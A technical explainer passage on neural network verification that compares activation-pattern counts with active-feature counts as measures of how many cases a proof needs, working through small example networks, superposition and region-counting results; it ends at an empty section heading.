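# Activation patterns and active features as measures of how many cases a neural network proof needs

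## The two counts and what a proof pays for

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained network does, whereas testing only samples its behaviour. For example, a proof might show that no slight change to a given photograph changes the label an image classifier assigns to it, or that a language model's average error over some collection of texts stays below a stated figure. These proofs take a great deal of computation. Each neuron puts a bend in the function the network computes, and a proof usually handles the bends by dividing the inputs into cases and bounding the network's behaviour in each.

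A proof can divide inputs into cases in two obvious ways. It can group inputs that switch on the same neurons, or it can use learned features and group inputs that share the same recognisable properties. Jason Gross, a researcher in interpretability and software verification, compared the two in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. In some sense, he said, "the first thing you do in a proof is you do case analysis". When a proof rests on features, each feature corresponds in some sense to a case. When it pushes intervals of possible values through the network, each nonlinearity (each bend) creates separate cases. The two methods can give enormously different numbers of cases for the same network, and it is far from obvious which number matters.

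### Neurons, patterns and regions

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, its bias. If the result is positive, the neuron is on and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the neuron is off and outputs zero. An activation pattern lists whether each ReLU neuron in a network is on or off for a given input. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share the same pattern.

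Within an activation region, every "on" neuron passes its sum through and every "off" neuron contributes nothing, so the output is a linear function of the input (strictly, linear plus a constant). The region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves convexity layer by layer. Requiring a first-layer neuron to be on, or off, restricts the inputs to one side of a flat cut through the input space. Once the first layer's states are fixed, each second-layer sum is also a linear function of the input, so fixing that neuron's state again restricts the inputs to one side of a flat cut. The same argument applies to each later layer. The region is the set of inputs on the required side of every cut, and such a set is always convex. This helps with a proof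 because computers can efficiently find the smallest value of a linear function over such a set, using linear programming.

A linear region, by contrast, is a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function, regardless of which neurons are active. Crossing from one activation region to the next switches a neuron on or off, but this may leave the linear function unchanged. For example, if every neuron in a later layer is off, changes in earlier layers don't affect the output, so many activation regions merge into one linear region. The weights may also happen to give two neighbouring activation regions the same function. A network therefore has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, though Hanin and Rolnick show that the two numbers are very similar for generic weights. They complain that the literature often conflates the two kinds of region. *Complexity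 of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) still does so, taking each linear region to correspond to a unique activation pattern.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use and orders the resulting counts, with activation regions always the most numerous. One of its examples is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Seven activation patterns occur, but two of them occur only on half-lines where y is zero, which leaves five regions with any area. Three of those five lie edge to edge and compute the same function, −y, so there are only three linear regions, with outputs 0, −x and −y. The −y region spans 225 degrees around the origin and is not convex.

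The choice of half-lines affects what a proof must show. Stargalla and colleagues count a neuron whose sum is exactly zero as off, so every input belongs to exactly one activation region. Hanin and Rolnick require each sum to be strictly positive or strictly negative, which leaves the boundaries in no region. A proof that uses the strict convention must also use the network's continuity to extend its bounds from the regions to their boundaries.

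Activation regions are the relevant kind of region for counting cases, because a proof that fixes the states of neurons separates them even if the function does not change between them. A proof can merge two activation regions into one case, but it must then show that a single argument covers both.

### Features and active-feature sets

A feature is a direction in a network's activations taken to stand for one property of the input, present with some strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, uses the word in this sense. In the notation of a recent survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with n for the number of features, the activation vector h of a layer is a weighted sum,

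h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength. The property might be "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Most properties are absent from most inputs, so most of the strengths are zero, and the list of strengths is then a sparse code. If at most k of them are ever non-zero at once, the code has sparsity k. The active-feature set of an input is the set of features with non-zero strength in it.

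A layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading off one feature also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. For n features with directions of unit length in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct features. With twice as many features as dimensions, the bound is n, so each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to at least 1 on average.

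Sparsity makes this tolerable. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and strengths that are never negative. If only one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly, because the interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish these two sets of active features.

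That example shows a weakness of using active-feature sets as cases. Running the network on an input is enough to find its activation pattern, but the active-feature set may not be recoverable from the activations. Even when it is, someone must first identify the features, which are usually unknown in a trained network. Researchers estimate them with methods such as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct the activations from a few directions at a time. Such a method can split one of the network's features into several, as Shi and colleagues note, so n depends partly on the method. Pattern counts have a milder version of this problem, because two networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of activation regions.

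Neither division refines the other. If a neuron's sum is f₁ − f₂, inputs with both features active can turn the neuron on or off, depending on which feature is stronger, so one active-feature set contains two activation patterns. If the sum is f₁ + f₂ and the strengths are never negative, the neuron is on for three different active-feature sets (either feature alone, or both), so one activation pattern contains all three. Knowing one count therefore gives no general bound on the other.

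### The cost of a proof by cases

A theorem about a network concerns some set of inputs X. A proof by cases covers X with groups of inputs C₁, …, C_M and gives, for each group Cᵢ, a proven lower bound bᵢ on the network's performance on every input in the group. If the theorem concerns the worst input, the proof's overall bound is the smallest bᵢ. If it concerns the average, the groups must not overlap, and the overall bound is the sum of the bᵢ, each weighted by the probability of its group. Gross pointed out in an AXRP interview that one can change the weights, or switch from the average to the worst case, without changing the proof strategy, though the bound may be much worse.

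The cost is then

cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M + c_cover,

where cᵢ is the cost of establishing the bound for group Cᵢ and c_cover is the cost of showing that the groups leave nothing out. If all the cases cost about the same and the cover is cheap, the total is roughly proportional to M, and the number of cases predicts it. Neither condition is safe to assume. A hundred cases that each need a heavy optimisation can easily cost more than a million that each need one multiplication.

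The two schemes differ in how a proof establishes that its cases cover every input. A neuron is either on or off, so a proof that splits on a neuron's state and treats both halves covers every input without further argument. Cases defined by active features may not cover every input. Over a finite list of inputs, the proof can check that each one has a code of the permitted form. Over a continuous set, it would need a separate argument that every point has such a code and that the code describes the point closely enough.

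Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, define how to measure the length of a proof about a network's performance. Each of their theorems gives a lower bound b on a network's expected score over a distribution of inputs. Each proof combines a written argument that a certain program returns a valid lower bound for any weights with a record of running that program on the particular network. The written argument is tiny compared with the network's weights, so they treat the length of the computation as the length of the proof. They measure it in floating-point operations and by how it grows with the size of the model and its input. A proof is compact if checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

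A proof is judged by both its length and its tightness, which is the bound divided by the true accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, treats each as its own case, and gets a perfectly tight bound. At the other extreme, a proof that uses no computation can correctly conclude that accuracy is at least zero. Gross told AXRP that if a network is always right, running it on half of the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50 per cent. Halving the number of cases this way also halves the bound, so a case count is not very informative without the tightness.

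Improving on this straight line requires a relaxation, which is a simpler set or function that contains the network's true behaviour and takes less computation to bound. One relaxation can cover many inputs or patterns at once, but it makes the bound looser. The bound stays useful only if the network treats those inputs in much the same way. Gross thinks short proofs are possible because a network that generalises does not handle every input specially.

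Proof cost here means the work of checking a finished proof, not the often much greater work of finding it. Gross told AXRP that the time spent studying a network, or training a tool to extract its features, does not count, and that a proof may contain a complicated string regardless of how hard the string was to find. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this allowance. Its proof scheme uses a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared across the layers of a language model, and supplies the feature code of every input along with the proof. The checker only confirms that the code, translated back into activations, is close to the real input, and never recomputes the code.

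Because of the same distinction, the difficulty of counting regions need not prevent a proof. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. (A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and hardly anyone expects a fast method for it.) But checking that a given pattern occurs is quick, and a proof needs only a set of cases that covers the inputs, not a count of the regions. One case may cover a thousand regions.

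It also matters whether X is finite. A theorem about a finite dataset never needs more cases than there are inputs, because a proof can always check each input separately. If nearly every input has its own activation pattern, splitting the proof by pattern saves almost no cases. A proof can't check every input in a continuous set, such as all the images within a small distance of a given photograph, so the brute-force option there is to check every activation pattern, of which there are finitely many. The feature-based scheme in *Interactions between crosscoder features* proves things about a finite dataset, while methods that verify image classifiers usually work on continuous sets, so comparing their case counts directly means comparing proofs of different theorems.

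### Two ladders of counts

"The number of activation patterns" can refer to at least five counts. The six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues is small enough that we can compute each one.

| Which patterns | Number in the six-neuron example |
|---|---|
| Every on/off list for N neurons, 2^N | 64 |
| The most that any weights could realise in this architecture | at most 49 with positive area |
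| Those realised in a given input set: the whole plane | 7, of which 5 have positive area |
| Those realised in a given input set: the square −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, 2 ≤ y ≤ 3 | 2 |
| Those visited by a dataset of points in that square with x below zero | 1 |
| Those a proof about the square has to separate | 1 or 2 |

The figure of 49 comes from three lines cutting a plane into at most seven pieces, and the second layer drawing at most three more lines within each piece, which cut it into at most seven again. The gap between the number of on/off lists one can write down and the number that can occur grows quickly with network size. With two inputs and a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, there are 1,048,576 lists, but 20 lines in general position cut the plane into only 211 pieces. A pattern is realised if at least one input in the set under study produces it. Hanin and Rolnick show that deep networks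 with random weights realise, on average, far fewer patterns than their architecture allows.

The last row of the table counts the cases a proof must check, which depends on the theorem and the bounding method as well as the network. On the square, only the neuron that computes max(0, x) is unstable, meaning that the bounds computed so far cannot show it to be always on or always off. The true output there is −max(0, x), which ranges from −1 to 0. Pushing intervals through the layers gives a range from −2 to 1, which proves in a single case that the output is at least −2. These intervals are too loose to prove that the output is at least −1, but splitting on the unstable neuron and using the exact linear function on each side proves it in two cases. A bounding method that keeps track of formulas would prove it in one case, because y enters the last layer twice with opposite signs and cancels.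 Branch and bound, the procedure behind many verifiers, avoids unnecessary cases automatically. It bounds the output over a whole set of inputs, splits the set only if the bound is too loose, and repeats on each part.

The case count for features falls in fewer steps than the count for activation patterns, and it falls further. The figures below use n = 1,536, the size of the main dictionary in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, and a sparsity of k = 10, chosen only for illustration.

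| Which feature combinations | Number for n = 1,536 and k = 10 |
|---|---|
| All sets of up to k features | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| The sets that occur in a dataset | no more than the number of inputs |
| Pairs of features | 1,178,880 |
| Single features | 1,536 |

The second and third rows differ in kind. Active-feature sets are cases in the ordinary sense, since each input has exactly one. Single features are not, since an input with ten active features falls under ten single features and forty-five pairs at the same time. A proof that handles features singly therefore makes a further claim instead of merging its cases into larger ones. It claims that the features' separate effects nearly add up to their joint effect, and it must account for the part of a layer's output that this misses, called the interaction error. The earlier neuron whose sum is f₁ − f₂, with no bias and both strengths equal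 to 1, is an example. Feature 1 alone gives an output of 1 and feature 2 alone gives 0, which predicts 1 for the two together, but the true output is 0.

Gross told AXRP that a proof could in theory add up the errors of single features without looking at pairs, but he would expect the bounds to be horrendous. Using pairs lets a proof compare each feature with the strongest one at a given point in the network, which takes roughly the compute of one network run multiplied by the square of the number of features. Where three or four features interact, the proof can use triples or quadruples at that point, but each such step makes it longer. A dictionary of 1,536 features has about 603 million triples. A proof can therefore keep its case count near the number of features by accepting an error term, much as a proof that uses a relaxation accepts error to reduce the number of activation patterns.

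Either scheme can look good if the counts are chosen to favor it. Comparing 2^N activation patterns with n features makes features look far better, but no sensible proof about neurons checks 2^N cases, and n cases are enough for a proof about features only if the interaction error is small enough to leave a useful bound. Comparing the few patterns around one photograph with all sets of up to k features unfairly favors activation patterns. A comparison is meaningful only if it specifies which count it uses for each scheme, the theorem that both proofs establish and the tightness they reach. With the theorem and tightness held fixed, which of these counts rises and falls with the computation needed to check the proof?

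## Networks small enough to count by hand

When a network has only a few neurons, a reader can list every activation pattern and active-feature set on paper and see how many cases a proof uses. The table does this for four networks. Feature strengths lie between 0 and 1, and a neuron whose sum is exactly zero counts as off.

| Network | Activation patterns | Active-feature sets | Cases in the proof |
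|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron that adds 20 features, at least one of them active | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1 |
| Ten neurons that all read the same feature | 10 | 1 | 10, or fewer for a looser bound |
| Twenty neurons that read one feature each, at most three active | 1,351 | 1,351 | 40 |
| Three neurons that read three features stored in a plane | 7 | 8 | 1 |

### One neuron, or one feature

The single neuron outputs ReLU(f₁ + … + f₂₀). If any feature is active, the sum is positive and the neuron is on, so one activation pattern covers all 2²⁰ − 1 non-empty active-feature sets. We can prove that the output is never smaller than the strongest feature in one line, because the output equals that feature plus nineteen non-negative numbers. A proof organised by active-feature sets would repeat this line more than a million times. If the weights were learned, the checker would also have to confirm that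 each weight is at least 1, which takes 20 comparisons.

The ten-neuron network reverses the counts, with more activation patterns than active-feature sets. Its one feature has strength a, where 0 < a ≤ 1, so the active-feature set never changes. Neuron j outputs ReLU(a − j/10) for j = 0, 1, …, 9, and is on when a is greater than j/10. The neurons switch on one after another as a rises, so ten of the 1,024 possible on/off patterns occur.

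Let S(a) be the sum of the ten outputs. At every multiple of a tenth, S(a) equals 5a² + a/2, and between those points it is a straight line slightly above that curve. Suppose the theorem bounds how far S rises above the curve. A proof that treats each pattern as a case compares a straight line with the curve in each of the ten cases and finds a largest gap of 0.0125. A proof with a single case can use the fact that the slope of S never falls, so S stays on or below the line 5.5a that joins its endpoints. This bounds the gap by 1.25, which is a hundred times looser. In general, M equal cases give a bound of 1.25/M² when M divides 10, so five cases give 0.05. The number of cases needed here therefore depends on how tight the theorem's bound is, up to a maximum of ten, one for each pattern, and it can't be inferred from the single active-feature set.

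### Twenty neurons with a feature each

In the third network, neuron i outputs yᵢ = ReLU(fᵢ − 0.1), and at most three of the twenty features are active, so there are 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 possible sets of active features. Neuron i is on when fᵢ is greater than 0.1. The features above 0.1 can be any set of up to three, so there are also 1,351 activation patterns. The two measures still group inputs differently. For example, an input with strengths 0.5 and 0.05 has two active features but turns on only one neuron.

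Suppose we want to prove that the total error, the sum of |fᵢ − yᵢ| over all twenty neurons, is at most 0.3. If neuron i is on, its error is exactly 0.1. If it is off, its output is zero and fᵢ is at most 0.1, so its error is at most 0.1. Inactive features have no error, and at most three features are active, so the total is at most 0.3. The proof uses two cases for each of the twenty neurons, 40 in all, and every input falls under twenty of them. Without the limit of three active features, the number of activation patterns and the number of sets of active features would both rise to 1,048,576, but the proof would still need only 40 cases, though its bound would loosen to 2.

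This works because the total error is a sum of terms that each depend on one neuron. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(y₁ − y₂). When neurons 1 and 2 are both on, their errors cancel and the result is exactly ReLU(f₁ − f₂), but bounds on single neurons prove only that it is within 0.1 of that value. Proving the exact result requires considering the two neurons together, and doing this for every pair means going through 190 pairs.

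### Three features in a plane

The fourth network stores the three features of the earlier example, 120 degrees apart in a plane. The dot product of two unit vectors at that angle is −½, so reading along the direction of feature 1 gives

z₁ = f₁ − ½(f₂ + f₃),

and the first neuron outputs ReLU(z₁). The other two neurons work in the same way.

Networks can learn this layout through training. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained networks to compress a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions, as Wx, and reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With the ReLU and sparse features, such a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which it does not do without the ReLU. For three equally common and important features in a plane, the best layout is the equilateral triangle. When features are rarely active, inputs with one active feature account for most of the training error, and the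 triangle lets the network reconstruct those inputs exactly. However, the network cannot represent the direction (1, 1, 1), in which all three strengths rise together.

That lost direction also determines which activation patterns occur. The three sums always add up to zero, so the neurons can never all be on. z₁ equals 3/2 times the amount by which f₁ exceeds the average of the three strengths, and the same holds for the other two neurons, so each neuron is on exactly when its feature is stronger than average. If all three strengths are equal, which happens only at the centre of the plane, every neuron is off. Otherwise one or two neurons are on, which gives six patterns, each filling a 60-degree wedge of the plane.

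When features 1 and 2 are active and feature 3 is absent, only neuron 1 is on if f₁ is at least twice f₂, only neuron 2 is on if f₂ is at least twice f₁, and both are on otherwise. Inputs with the active-feature set {1, 2} can therefore produce three activation patterns. Conversely, the pattern with only neuron 1 on can come from four active-feature sets: {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

A proof that the outputs stay close to the true strengths needs no split into patterns, because a ReLU's output changes by no more than its input does:

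|ReLU(u) − ReLU(v)| ≤ |u − v|.

Since f₁ is not negative, it equals ReLU(f₁), so

|ReLU(z₁) − f₁| ≤ |z₁ − f₁| = ½(f₂ + f₃).

If at most k features are active and feature 1 is one of them, at most k − 1 others contribute, each with strength at most 1, so the error is at most (k − 1)/2. If feature 1 is inactive, z₁ is zero or negative, so the output is correctly zero. This argument holds whichever neurons are on. It would also reduce the 40 cases of the twenty-neuron network to 20.

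The error bound is 0 for one active feature, ½ for two and 1 for three. The bound at k = 3 is trivial, because outputs and strengths both lie between 0 and 1 and can never differ by more than 1. It is still exact, since strengths (1, 1, 1) give three outputs of 0 and so an error of 1. The bound at k = 2 is also exact, since strengths (1, 1, 0) give outputs of ½, ½ and 0 and so an error of ½. Splitting the inputs further therefore cannot improve the bounds, and checking all seven patterns would take more work to reach the same numbers.

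The error at k = 2 comes from the readout, because the plane still contains enough information to recover both strengths. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with red, green and blue as the three features. A salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) lands on the same point as a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0), but if at most two features may be present, each point comes from only one set of strengths. A decoder can recover those strengths by subtracting the smallest of the three sums from each of them and multiplying the results by 2/3. For strengths (1, ½, 0) the sums are ¾, 0 and −¾. The ReLU readout loses feature 2 entirely, while this decoder returns all three strengths exactly. This is why Shi and colleagues insist that a claim about recovering features must specify both the permitted inputs and the readout. A proof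 about a network has to use that network's own readout.

### From three features to n

The argument carries over to n features with unit-length directions. Let m be the largest absolute overlap (dot product) between two different directions. The error on a feature is at most m times the total strength of the other features, so it is at most (k − 1)m if the feature is active. For an inactive feature the limit is km, because overlaps may now be positive and k other features can together turn on its neuron. If no overlap is positive, as in the triangle, inactive features have no error and the limit of (k − 1)m holds for every feature.

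To find m, the checker computes n(n − 1)/2 dot products. For the earlier dictionary of 1,536 features, one dot product per pair covers every set of up to ten active features. The bound is useful only if m is small, which depends on the trained model.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues get a sharper test from the same dot products by assuming each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. They ask whether some biases make the ReLU outputs positive for exactly the active features. For each feature, the test adds up its k largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps. With unit-length directions, recovery works for every set of up to k features if and only if this sum is below 1 for every feature. The test counts k positive overlaps because k active features can raise the reading of an absent feature, but only k − 1 negative overlaps because a present feature's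 reading can be lowered only by the other k − 1 active features. In the triangle, the sum is (k − 1)/2, so recovery works at k = 2 and fails at k = 3.

One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7, the smallest possible size. The paper's formula guarantees recovery for up to three active features, so 1,225 dot products are enough to prove recovery for 20,876 sets of active features. The paper also plots an input with six active features that the same network recovers correctly. The guaranteed limit is lower because it has to hold for every set, including the rare ones whose interference all points the same way.

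This gap grows with the number of dimensions d. When n is much larger than d, the largest overlap cannot be much below 1/√d, so guarantees that cover every set of k active features stop holding when k is around √d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if each feature is active at random and independently, and the directions are spread evenly enough, recovery almost always succeeds with up to roughly d/log n active features. A theorem about average performance could use this much higher limit, but features in real data are seldom independent.

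The constants can also be severe. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves that in a code with random directions, the largest overlap is very probably at most 6√(log d / d) once d is large enough. A decoder that applies a threshold to each reading then recovers every set of s present-or-absent features, as long as 6s√(log d / d) stays below ½ with room for any noise. At d = 10,000, this condition allows only two active features. Thresholding is still valuable because it tolerates interference that doesn't push a reading across the threshold. The paper shows that a purely linear readout, by contrast, cannot reduce its error far below 1/√d when features far outnumber dimensions.

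### How many active sets a layer can hold

Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists of numbers from a few linear measurements, limit how many sets of active features any readout can tell apart. A layer with d dimensions takes d measurements of the n feature strengths. With perfect precision, 2k dimensions can be enough to identify every k-sparse list, meaning one with at most k non-zero strengths, but then a tiny disturbance may change the answer completely. Useful recovery has to be stable, meaning that if the list is not quite k-sparse, the recovery error should be at most a constant multiple of the error of the best k-sparse approximation.

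Known schemes achieve this kind of recovery with about k log(n/k) measurements. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk, Price and colleagues, 2011) proves that no scheme can do better by more than a constant factor. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stress that this limit holds even for a decoder with unlimited computing power.

A packing argument shows where the logarithm comes from. For some constant c, there is a family of about (n/k)^(ck) k-feature sets in which any two differ in a sizeable fraction of their members. Stable recovery requires a small region around each set's activation vector in which every point decodes to something close to that set, so the regions cannot overlap. The regions are copies of one shape, and they all fit inside a larger copy that is wider by only a constant factor. In d dimensions, the larger copy has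 room for at most C^d of them, where C is another constant. So (n/k)^(ck) is at most C^d, and taking logarithms shows that d must be at least a constant times k log(n/k).

The same inequality also limits the number of active-feature sets. There are at most (en/k)^k sets of up to k features, where e is about 2.718, and the logarithm of this number is roughly k log(n/k) when n is several times k. The number of active-feature sets that a layer with stable recovery can distinguish therefore grows at most exponentially in d. The upper bound on activation patterns, 2^N, is also exponential, so comparing the two bounds is little help in choosing between the two ways of dividing inputs.

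*Toy Models of Superposition* adds two qualifications. Its networks may store fewer features than compressed sensing allows, because they decode with only one linear map and a ReLU. The exponential capacity also requires the number of active features, k, to stay small as the total number of features, n, grows. If each feature has a fixed chance of being active, k grows in proportion to n, and the number of features that fit is only proportional to the number of dimensions.

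### Computing with stored features

The networks so far only add features or read them back, but a useful layer must also compute new features from old ones. When features are either 0 or 1, one neuron can compute whether features 1 and 2 are both present, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, p features need p(p − 1)/2 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to share neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it turns on when at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether features 1 and 2 are both present, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are ten such neurons, and one of them also reads feature 3. If all three features are present,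 that neuron outputs 2, the other nine output 1, and the average is 1.1 instead of 1.

A ReLU's output changes by no more than its input, so we can also bound this error without splitting into cases. Let q be the largest fraction of a pair's shared neurons that also read any one other feature. Each other active feature raises the average by at most q, so with at most s active features the error is at most sq. A checker can find q by counting the neurons that each triple of features shares. Because the network computes pairs of features, the check has to cover triples instead of pairs. This takes about p³/6 counts, which still does not depend on the number of active-feature sets.

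With sharing, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log p, for a fixed s and a fixed permitted error. Hänni and colleagues extend the construction to inputs that are themselves in superposition. A theorem in their paper requires about √p neurons for this, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the abstract gives the larger figure of p^(2/3). These figures count only the neurons in the layer. Reading off the answers also takes one direction for each pair.

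Passing the answers on in superposition also takes dimensions. If k of the p input features are active, k(k − 1)/2 pairs are active. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives each pair an independent random direction and finds that reading the answers takes slightly more than 8 × (active pairs) × log(all pairs) dimensions. With 1,000 features and ten active, there are 45 active pairs among 499,500, and the formula gives about 4,700 dimensions. This figure is a rough guide, because the result is proved only in the limit of large numbers. The formula has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit, with active pairs in place of active features.

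*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a layer with N neurons can compute at most about N²/log N features if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, although it could store exponentially many. The proof assumes that one architecture must be able to compute any chosen list of F pairs, with only its parameters changing. Different lists need different parameters, and there are so many lists that the parameters must hold on the order of F log F bits. The limit follows because the layer has only about N² weights. Adler and Shavit also build a network that computes F pairs without error using about √F log F neurons, close to the minimum, when only a fixed number of inputs are active.

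Checking every pair of computed features in a proof takes at most about N⁴ comparisons on the tasks Adler and Shavit study. That may take a lot of computation, but N⁴ grows far more slowly than 2^N.

It is less settled whether training produces such computation. Researchers had proposed one example, a small trained network with fewer hidden neurons than ReLU functions to compute. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that this network does not compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changes the training objective to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, and argues that the resulting network does. The paper describes this network with three parameters. Replacing the learned weights with hand-designed binary codes of the same form gave a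 loss only about 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network.

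## Small trained networks whose activation regions were counted

Even a modest trained network has too many activation patterns to list on paper, but a computer can count the regions that a line or plane through the input space crosses. Most of the counts below are for networks with 96 neurons, usually in three layers of 32. Since each neuron can be on or off, such a network has 2⁹⁶ possible activation patterns, about 8 × 10²⁸. The number that actually occur depends on the weights and the number of inputs.

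### Weights chosen to produce many regions

With weights chosen by hand, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The simplest example is a sawtooth, a construction that Matus Telgarsky used in 2015 to show what depth adds to a network. It has one input x between 0 and 1. Each layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − ½), and passes on

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Only the second neuron switches, at x = ½. The next layer applies T to the result. Since T(x) crosses ½ at x = ¼ and x = ¾, the second layer adds two boundaries. The third adds four, and d layers give 2ᵈ activation regions. A network with 96 neurons in 48 layers therefore has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ regions between 0 and 1.

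A proof that the output stays between 0 and 1 can ignore nearly all of them. Checking that T maps this interval into itself takes two cases, one for each state of the second neuron, so repeating the check at every layer takes 96 cases in total.

Guido Montúfar and colleagues published a version for several inputs in 2014, and *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) gives explicit formulas for it. Each hidden layer folds each of the n₀ inputs into p pieces, where p is the layer's width divided by n₀. With L − 1 hidden layers, the network has p^(n₀(L−1)) linear regions, so the number of regions grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. With two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, p is 16 and the network has 16⁶ regions, or about 17 million.

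The layer-by-layer count used earlier for the six-neuron network also gives an upper limit here. Each layer's 32 lines cut a region into at most 529 pieces, so three layers give at most 529³, or about 148 million, regions. The maximum for this network therefore lies between 17 million and 148 million. In 2018, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam tightened this kind of bound by using the fact that a layer with few active neurons passes on fewer dimensions for the next layer to cut, but this makes no difference for two inputs and layers this wide.

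### The hyperplane formula

The figure of 529 comes from a classical formula. A neuron in the first layer switches on at a hyperplane, which is a point on a line, a line in a plane, and in general a flat cut with one dimension fewer than the space. If N hyperplanes are in general position (as randomly chosen ones are), they cut n-dimensional space into

R(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N hyperplanes.

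This is because the first N − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into R(N − 1, n − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So R(N, n) = R(N − 1, n) + R(N − 1, n − 1), and the sum above satisfies this rule. Hyperplanes in special positions, such as parallel ones, produce fewer regions.

A network with one hidden layer and random weights has exactly R(N, n) activation regions. When N is much larger than n, this is close to Nⁿ/n!. For 96 neurons the formula gives the following counts.

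| Dimensions | Regions cut by 96 hyperplanes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 4,657 |
| 3 | 147,537 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 96 or more | 2⁹⁶, about 7.9 × 10²⁸ |

In the last row, every on/off list occurs. If a single hidden layer has no more neurons than inputs and its weight vectors are linearly independent, we can pick any on/off list and solve linear equations for an input that produces it.

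### Deep networks with random weights

Hanin and Rolnick prove a similar bound for deep networks, as an average over random weights. Take a network with N neurons and n inputs, and a cube in the input space whose side is longer than a certain minimum. The expected number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

- (TN)ⁿ/n! if N is at least n;
- 2^N if N is at most n.

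T is a constant that does not depend on N. The theorem applies to single-output feed-forward networks in which no two connections share a weight. This rules out convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick believe similar results hold for them. The weights must have a probability density, and so must the biases, even once all the weights and the other biases are fixed.

The network must also meet two conditions. First, some constant C_grad must bound the gradient of each neuron's weighted sum with respect to the input: at every input and for every whole number m ≥ 1, the average of the m-th power of the gradient's length is at most C_grad^m. Second, the joint density of any k biases, given everything else, must never exceed C_bias^k. The constant T and the minimum side of the cube depend on C_grad and C_bias.

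The bound is easiest to derive for a network with one input. A region ends where some neuron's weighted sum z(x) crosses the threshold b set by its bias, so the number of regions on an interval is at most 1 plus the total number of crossings. As z rises from u to v, it crosses the threshold only if b lies between u and v. The probability of this is at most C_bias(v − u), because the density of b is at most C_bias. Over all the rises and falls, the expected number of crossings is therefore at most C_bias times the total distance that z travels up and down. On average, that distance is at most C_grad times the length of the interval. Each neuron therefore adds, on average, at most C_bias · C_grad regions per unit of length, whichever layer it is in. With n inputs, having about N boundaries per unit of length in every direction suggests about Nⁿ regions per unit of volume.

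The sawtooth escapes this bound because its slope doubles at every layer. By the last of its 48 layers, the sum swings between 0 and 1 about 10¹⁴ times, crossing the threshold of ½ midway through each swing. Hanin and Rolnick argue that random initial weights are unlikely to produce gradients this large, or thresholds this well placed, and that gradient descent has difficulty learning them.

"Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns" (NeurIPS 2019) describes its bound on the number of activation regions as independent of depth. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that depth may well influence the constants in the bound. The theorem could then mean only that regions are few for some settings of the weights, which the reviewer did not find surprising. The published paper partly answers this objection by showing that, for fully connected networks with standard random weights, the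 limit on one of the constants, C_grad, depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. This sum is 3/32 for three layers of 32 neurons, but 24 for 48 layers of two. The bound is therefore nearly independent of depth for wide networks, but not for deep, narrow ones.

### Counts during training

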